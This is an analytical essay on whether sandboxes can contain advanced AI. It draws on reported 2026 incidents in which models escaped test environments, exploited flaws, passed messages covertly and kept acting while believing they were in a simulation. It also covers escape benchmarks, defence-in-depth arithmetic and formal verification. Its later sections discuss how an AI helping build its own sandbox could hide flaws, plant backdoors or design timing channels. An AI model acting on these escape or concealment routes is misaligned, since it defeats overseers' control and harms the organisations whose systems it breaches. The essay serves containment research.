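The Next Web writes that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". That is fair for the cases it describes, but not for every incident in 2026.

| Case | Network access that the operators intended | How the models got more |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | A few chosen services | The model developed an exploit after a user told it to escape |
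| OpenAI, May to July | For most of the tests, only package downloads through a shared service | Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service |
| Anthropic's outside tests, from April | None | The connection was open by mistake |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Apparently none | The testing company had misconfigured the test |
| AISI, July | The open internet | The models did not need more |

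In the first two cases, models defeated a restriction that was in place. Anthropic draws the same contrast, writing that OpenAI's models exploited a new vulnerability while its own used "an open path". Settings also contributed to the OpenAI incident, because a shared login with permission to write files let the agents exchange messages without any exploit. But fixing the login would not have removed the unknown flaws. After OpenAI removed the login from new tests in early July, the agents found another way to communicate.

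An open connection explains how a model could reach a real target, but not why it continued after seeing evidence that the target was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after its first report, Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also said that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. This account gives the models' behaviour more weight than the first report, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values.

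Test results also suggest that configuring sandboxes well would not be enough. In March, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that leading models could reliably escape badly configured containers when told to, but failed on the hardest cases. A later update to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that Mythos Preview had saturated the public version of the test. In November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reported that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

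### What these cases imply about stronger sandboxes

The incidents are strong evidence against relying on an ordinary sandbox to hold a current model. OpenAI is a wealthy company with a professional security team, and it had tested the sandbox beforehand. Its agents still found flaws the company didn't know about, and they did so while trying to pass a test. It would be hard to argue that the same kind of sandbox would hold a more able system that was determined to get out.

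The public record overrepresents sandbox failures, because a sandbox that holds rarely makes the news. Still, Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of the company's sandbox software, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes. In the OpenAI incident, agents took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, which confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not compromised. But both results are weak evidence that the isolation is secure if the models had no reason to try harder, and models that can exploit a configuration mistake may not need to break the isolation itself.

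None of these incidents tested a formally verified system based on object capabilities, so they neither refute nor support the argument for one. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from a container to the machine underneath. A verified kernel is meant to rule out that kind of error. But the agents also exploited the package service, an ordinary program they had permission to use. Even a perfect kernel would have allowed them to connect to it, because the access policy did, and they could have exploited it in the same way.

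To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a different policy, such as giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages, prepared in advance, with no connection to the service that downloaded them. The agents would then have had no route to the internet through that service and no shared place to leave messages. However, an agent couldn't have installed a package missing from its copy, which is presumably why developers prefer a live service. As with the HACMS helicopter, the security would have come mainly from where the designers put the boundaries.

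The kernel made little difference in the cases at Irregular and AISI, because the models had an internet connection, by mistake at Irregular and on purpose at AISI, and even a verified kernel would have let them use it. Writing a formal policy that the models should have no connection, and checking the real system against it, might have exposed the mistake at Irregular before the tests began. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation.

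The incidents also partly support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers won't keep an AI in a box. OpenAI writes that its old controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had started a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. But both companies later paused some of their work and made real sacrifices to strengthen their sandboxes, which is more than one would expect if the claim were right. They did so after models had already broken into other organisations' systems, and in these cases the damage was small enough to repair.

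## Whether greater ability favours the attacker or the defender

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found flaws that its staff had missed. Defenders can use similar models to find flaws first, so it isn't obvious which side gains more as AI improves.

Attackers are usually said to have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to close them all. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepts that this used to be true. It writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that it never expected to remove every flaw, and tried only to make attacks so expensive that few people could afford them. It now thinks defenders can win, because "the defects are finite" and AI makes all of them cheap to find.

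In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas argues that a program has some number of vulnerabilities, and fixing one leaves one fewer. The number could in theory reach zero, though probably nobody would know that it had. Any later change, even one meant to fix a flaw, could add a new one.

This argument applies better to a sandbox than to a browser. Firefox is huge and changes constantly, whereas a designer can build a sandbox on a small program, finish searching it for flaws before the AI runs, and then leave it unchanged. The number of flaws can still be very large, even if it is finite.

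### Sparse or dense

Security researchers disagreed about this long before AI could help them. In the early 2000s, Eric Rescorla asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* whether the effort spent on finding flaws had produced any measurable benefit.

In 2014, people were debating whether the US government should fix the flaws it discovered or keep them for attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If there are few, each fix removes a meaningful share of them, and quite possibly one that an enemy already knows about. If there are many, two parties who search separately will mostly find different flaws, so a fix by one hardly affects the other.

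Kill Screen reproduces an argument that Dan Geer, another security specialist, made in a conference speech that year. He said that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all and publish them. He added that machine-written software might change his analysis, but he couldn't say in which direction.

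Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

A sandbox may have few enough flaws that defenders can realistically find them all, or so many that a capable AI will almost certainly find one they missed. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that intense study can make flaws rare in a particular program, but that the world has so much code, and adds to it so quickly, that fixes don't noticeably reduce the total number of flaws. This view favours the designer of a sandbox, who has to secure only the programs on which the sandbox depends.

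*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered flaws. This is plausible for large programs that keep changing, but much less so for a few thousand lines of code that nobody changes.

A rough calculation shows how much a program's size matters. Geer (2019) cites Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who estimated that code contains 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would contain about 1,000 vulnerabilities, and 7,500 lines, the size of seL4's verified C code, would contain 0.75 on average. If flaws occurred at random, the smaller program would have a 47% chance of containing none, even if it had not been verified.

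But the rate of vulnerabilities varies greatly. A commenter on the Errata Security post quotes a report of an Air Force scan that found one critical vulnerability per 70 lines, more than 140 times Wysopal's rate. At that rate even a small program would contain about a hundred critical vulnerabilities, so keeping a program small helps a great deal only if the code is also good.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

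Geer (2015) suggested measuring density with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds a flaws in a program, a second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = (a × b) / m

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 50. If both teams found 20 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 100, of which they have found 70. If they found only two of the same flaws, the estimated total is 1,000, of which more than 900 remain undiscovered.

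In 2026, developers reported that different people were finding the same bugs, which is encouraging by this measure. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that most were now correct, and that every day two different people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. A contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) advised treating any flaw that a language model finds as already public.

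But the formula assumes the two searches are independent. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, attributed the duplicates to "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Two teams using the same model will find many of the same flaws even if there are thousands of others the model can't recognise, and the estimate will then be much too low.

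The Linux kernel seems to have many flaws left to find. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University, who found about 300 flaws in the kernel using older OpenAI models. Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found 479. The students then gave their models a better search procedure and found about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known flaws, they found about 1,000. The count more than tripled as the search improved, so it isn't yet close to its limit. Containers share the host's kernel, which makes them a poor choice for confining a model that is better at finding flaws than the students' models.

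Firefox's record is more encouraging for defenders. Its developers fixed 22 flaws found with one Claude model and then 271 found with an early version of Mythos Preview. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post from 2026, guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs they examined. If the 271 were that share of Firefox's flaws, between 68 and 116 remained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That falls within the range, but it may be a coincidence, since Firefox's code had changed in the meantime and the next model might find another hundred. Still, the number fell from 271 to 81, as one would expect if defenders were using up a limited supply of flaws.

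### Three calculations

Suppose that a sandbox has ten flaws, any of which would let the AI out, and that defenders find each one with probability 0.9. The chance that they find all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each of ten flaws, they have about a 35% chance of finding all ten. Raising the chance for each flaw to 99% raises the chance of finding them all to 90%. That chance falls sharply as the number of flaws grows. With 1,000 flaws, a 99% chance of finding each gives only a 0.004% chance of finding them all, and defenders would need about a 99.99% chance for each to get back to 90%. These figures assume that defenders find or miss each flaw independently, which is pessimistic for them. If a search method that works on one flaw also works on the rest, a 90% chance of finding each of ten flaws gives a chance of finding them all that is closer to 90% than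 to 35%.

Now suppose that three layers surround the AI and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000

It is optimistic to assume that layers of defence fail independently, because they might share a processor, a cryptographic library or an administrator's password. Suppose three layers have a 1 in a million chance of all failing independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that all three share, the total risk is slightly over 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times worse. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would barely reduce it.

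Layers can also fail together because one attacker is good at defeating all of them. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay quoted by LWN (2026), describes a stack of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors as "an iterated version of the same problem" for an AI agent. The 1 in 100 figure therefore depends on the attacker's ability. If a better model has an even chance of getting through each layer, it gets through all three one time in eight. Layers that require different skills should be less likely to fail together. For example, a model that can defeat a hypervisor may still be unable to forge a signature or cross an air gap.

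The last calculation is like the earlier one for 1,200 agents, but concerns repeated attempts by a single AI. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This result depends on each attempt being independent and having the same small chance of success. That could be true of an attack that relies on luck, such as a memory error in the right place, or on a guard who is careless one time in a thousand. But the 0.1% might instead be people's estimate of the chance that the sandbox has any flaw at all. If it has none, every attempt will fail, so the AI's chance of ever succeeding is still at most 0.1% even after 1,000 attempts.

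Much of the disagreement about containment is about which of these two descriptions fits. People who expect an AI to get out eventually think any attempt might break a sandbox. People who trust verified software think a sandbox either has a hole or doesn't. The first description fits most sandboxes in use and the people who operate them, while the second fits a formally verified kernel on reliable hardware.

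### Whether lesser minds can build something secure

The most pessimistic position is that no complicated system designed by people could withstand a superintelligence. Such an AI would find flaws that people miss and act faster than people respond. Layered defences rely partly on delay, but a layer that takes a human attacker two days to breach might take an AI two minutes. The AI can also choose where to attack, so the system is only as secure as its weakest route out.

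These arguments are good ones about complicated systems, but they don't show that a less capable mind can never build something secure. Anyone who has memorised correct play at noughts and crosses can draw against a superintelligence, because the game is small enough for people to work out completely. The same person would lose to it at chess, which is too complex for that. Whether people can contain a much more capable AI therefore depends on whether they can make the sandbox simple enough to understand thoroughly without making it useless.

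A proof is one way to work out a system completely. Peterson and colleagues argue that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". They infer that people can build systems that would withstand AI far beyond the human level before such AI exists. This seems right for the properties a proof covers. The weak points are the assumptions outside the proof, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledge the one about hardware. They also can't rule out that an AI would persuade its handlers to release it, but they think such gullibility is implausible. The AI-box games are some evidence that they are too confident.

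### The adoption obstacle

Adequate methods may have existed for decades, but few people use them. Peterson and colleagues blame the cost of switching, because an industry worth trillions of dollars is already built on insecure foundations. They write that if a secure mechanism costs even 3% more than an insecure one, widespread adoption becomes very unlikely.

A small company has little reason to pay for better security, because it can follow the same flawed practices as everyone else and rely on attackers to prefer bigger targets. By the time it becomes a target, it has enough money to manage its security problems without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues didn't expect a major breach to change this. They predicted that frightened organisations would put more effort into familiar techniques because these are the recognised best practices, even though they can't work.

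They call their solution a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. Developers would build secure systems inside the existing ones, where the new systems could do useful work from the start without replacing everything at once. Once enough software ran on the new systems, the old ones would become obsolete. One early step is to run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. Personal computers displaced mainframes in much this way, after first doing jobs that mainframes didn't do. Earthquake building codes are similarly gradual, requiring owners to strengthen old buildings when they renovate.

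In 2017 they also predicted that software able to discover new flaws while attacking a target would arrive before AI surpassed people in general ability, and that existing systems wouldn't survive it. Such attacks might finally make insecure software impractical to keep, but they could also destroy a lot of it. OpenAI's agents did discover unknown flaws during their attack, so the first part of the prediction has come true.

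Defenders' response so far is mixed. Fixing security flaws takes up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). OpenAI's redesigned sandboxes also use familiar techniques, including virtual machines and network restrictions. But Aas expects developers to keep moving to programming languages that prevent memory errors, partly because AI makes it easier to convert old code.

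Secure systems seem easier to adopt for containment than for the internet, because an AI company can secure its own test machines without waiting for anyone else to switch and doesn't need to keep every old program working. OpenAI already accepts a much larger overhead for monitoring, so an extra 3% shouldn't prevent adoption. Delay is probably a bigger problem, because a secure system that held up a new model by months would seriously disadvantage a company in a race.

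### Whether AI will harden software faster than it breaks it

Mozilla's developers are optimistic that AI will help defenders. They argue that attackers used to have an advantage because machines missed some flaws that people could find, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one. If machines can find every flaw that people can, this advantage disappears. The developers had seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They also doubt that future models will discover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in parts that they could reason about.

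*Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a more general version of the argument. The flaws an attacker can use are the ones she has found minus the ones the defender has also found and fixed. If a program has N flaws, the defender finds a share p and the attacker independently finds a share q, the number left for the attacker to use is

N × q × (1 − p)

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender of equal ability search for them independently. If each finds 5%, the attacker has about 48 flaws that the defender missed. At 50% she has 250, at 95% she is back to about 48, and at 99% she has about 10. Equal gains in ability therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. This fits the post's forecast of a difficult 2026 and 2027 followed by a long-run advantage for defence.

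If both sides use the same model, their findings overlap more than the formula assumes, which helps the defender further. Even an AI much better than the defender's tools can exploit only the flaws the defender missed. But an average of ten such flaws is far too many for a sandbox, because one may be enough to escape. If the program starts with only ten flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the average number the attacker finds and the defender misses is about 0.1.

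Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed. Schneier (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026) agreed in April that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that a freely available model could do this before the fix reached Firefox's users. Many older devices never receive updates. An operator with one sandbox can install a fix the same day, but the sandbox stays vulnerable until they do. The Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was already public.

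In the past, attackers left most known flaws alone because few people had the skill and time to turn them into working attacks. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* compares about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with about 240 that a US government agency added to its list of vulnerabilities attackers were using. AI is removing this protection. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working attacks that raised a program's privileges. Designers can no longer assume that a known flaw is too hard to exploit.

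Fixing flaws individually may not be enough. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor recalls an old program with several hundred thousand lines of code in which every database command was vulnerable. The commands mixed instructions with text from users, so a user could supply text that the database treated as an instruction. Instead of reviewing each command, the team wrote a single function that kept the two apart, and an automatic check rejected any code that reached the database another way. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept them from coming back. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, writes that a similar approach would work for six of the ten most common causes of the flaws attackers used in 2025.

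In the first calculation, Gaynor's method reduces the number of flaws instead of raising the chance of finding each one. Object capabilities and languages that prevent memory errors do the same. This seems the better approach for a sandbox, because defenders don't have to find flaws before the AI does if the design makes those flaws impossible.

### Schneier's case against control

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, written after the OpenAI incident, Schneier argues that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defence. The controls he lists include restricting models to selected users, export controls, blocking certain requests, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these apply in only some countries, and most don't affect a model that people run on their own computers. He expects any technical lead held by American companies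 to last only a few months. He also objects that restrictions keep the best models from defenders, as happened to Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack.

Most of this argument concerns how widely AI will spread rather than whether a sandbox can hold. His list doesn't include sandboxes, and a company can confine its own model securely whatever anyone else does. But if he is right, confinement by a few careful companies would only briefly delay the release of similar models without it. It would still protect the world from the most capable models while their developers tested them, and a lead of a few months is long enough for that to matter. Calling controls "futile" therefore seems too strong, even if they can't work for ever.

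Schneier's recommendation would also help containment, because Linux, hypervisors and network software protect both the public and AI sandboxes. His most troubling remark for containment is that, if models keep improving, "software written by older models will be attacked by newer ones". A company faces this problem if it uses its current model to build or inspect a sandbox for a newer one.

### Whether an AI can help build its own sandbox

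The company could ask the new model to inspect the sandbox, since it is better at finding flaws than anything else available. People can check any flaw it reports, but if it reports none, they can't confirm that none exist. A model trying to escape could leave out the most useful flaw. Even an honest model might stop searching too early, as Mythos at first did with AES.

Engineers could plant known flaws and see how many the model reports. If it reports 95 out of 100, that is evidence that it can find such flaws and tends to report them. But it might identify which flaws were planted and still conceal a real one. Using models from several companies would make a flaw less likely to go unreported, since every model would have to miss or conceal it, though similar training may lead them to miss the same flaws.

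An AI that writes the sandbox's code could put a flaw there deliberately. Mozilla's developers warn that AI-written programs may outgrow human understanding, and people can't find a hidden flaw by reading code they don't understand. Reading the source code may not reveal a flaw even when the code is simple. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the login program when compiling it, and added the code for doing this to new versions of itself. Nothing suspicious appeared in the source code of either program.

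Independent proof checking removes much of this problem because operators can refuse any code that lacks a valid proof, as in proof-carrying code. A proof that extends to the machine code, like the one for seL4, would also expose a compiler backdoor like Thompson's if the backdoor made the code violate its specification. Proofs take too much work for the Firefox team to use this method on a whole browser, but a sandbox's kernel is small enough.

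As a reader of LWN points out, proof checkers can have bugs, and a capable AI might look for one that makes the checker accept a false proof. People can reduce this risk by running a second, independently written checker. But both checkers test the proof against the same specification, so neither would catch an error in the specification.

A specification also leaves things out, so many different programs can satisfy it, and an AI that writes the code can choose among them. It could choose a kernel that meets every requirement about memory and messages but leaks secrets through timing, which the proof doesn't cover. Such a channel might appear by accident in code written by a human, but an AI could design one for its own later use.

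It would be safer for people to write the kernel and the specification, and for the AI to supply only the proof. The checkers would run on a separate machine and report only whether the proof is valid, and the operators would then delete the proof. This could help verify the versions of seL4 that the existing proofs don't cover, such as those that run on several processor cores. The AI might refuse or fail, but none of its code would end up in the sandbox.
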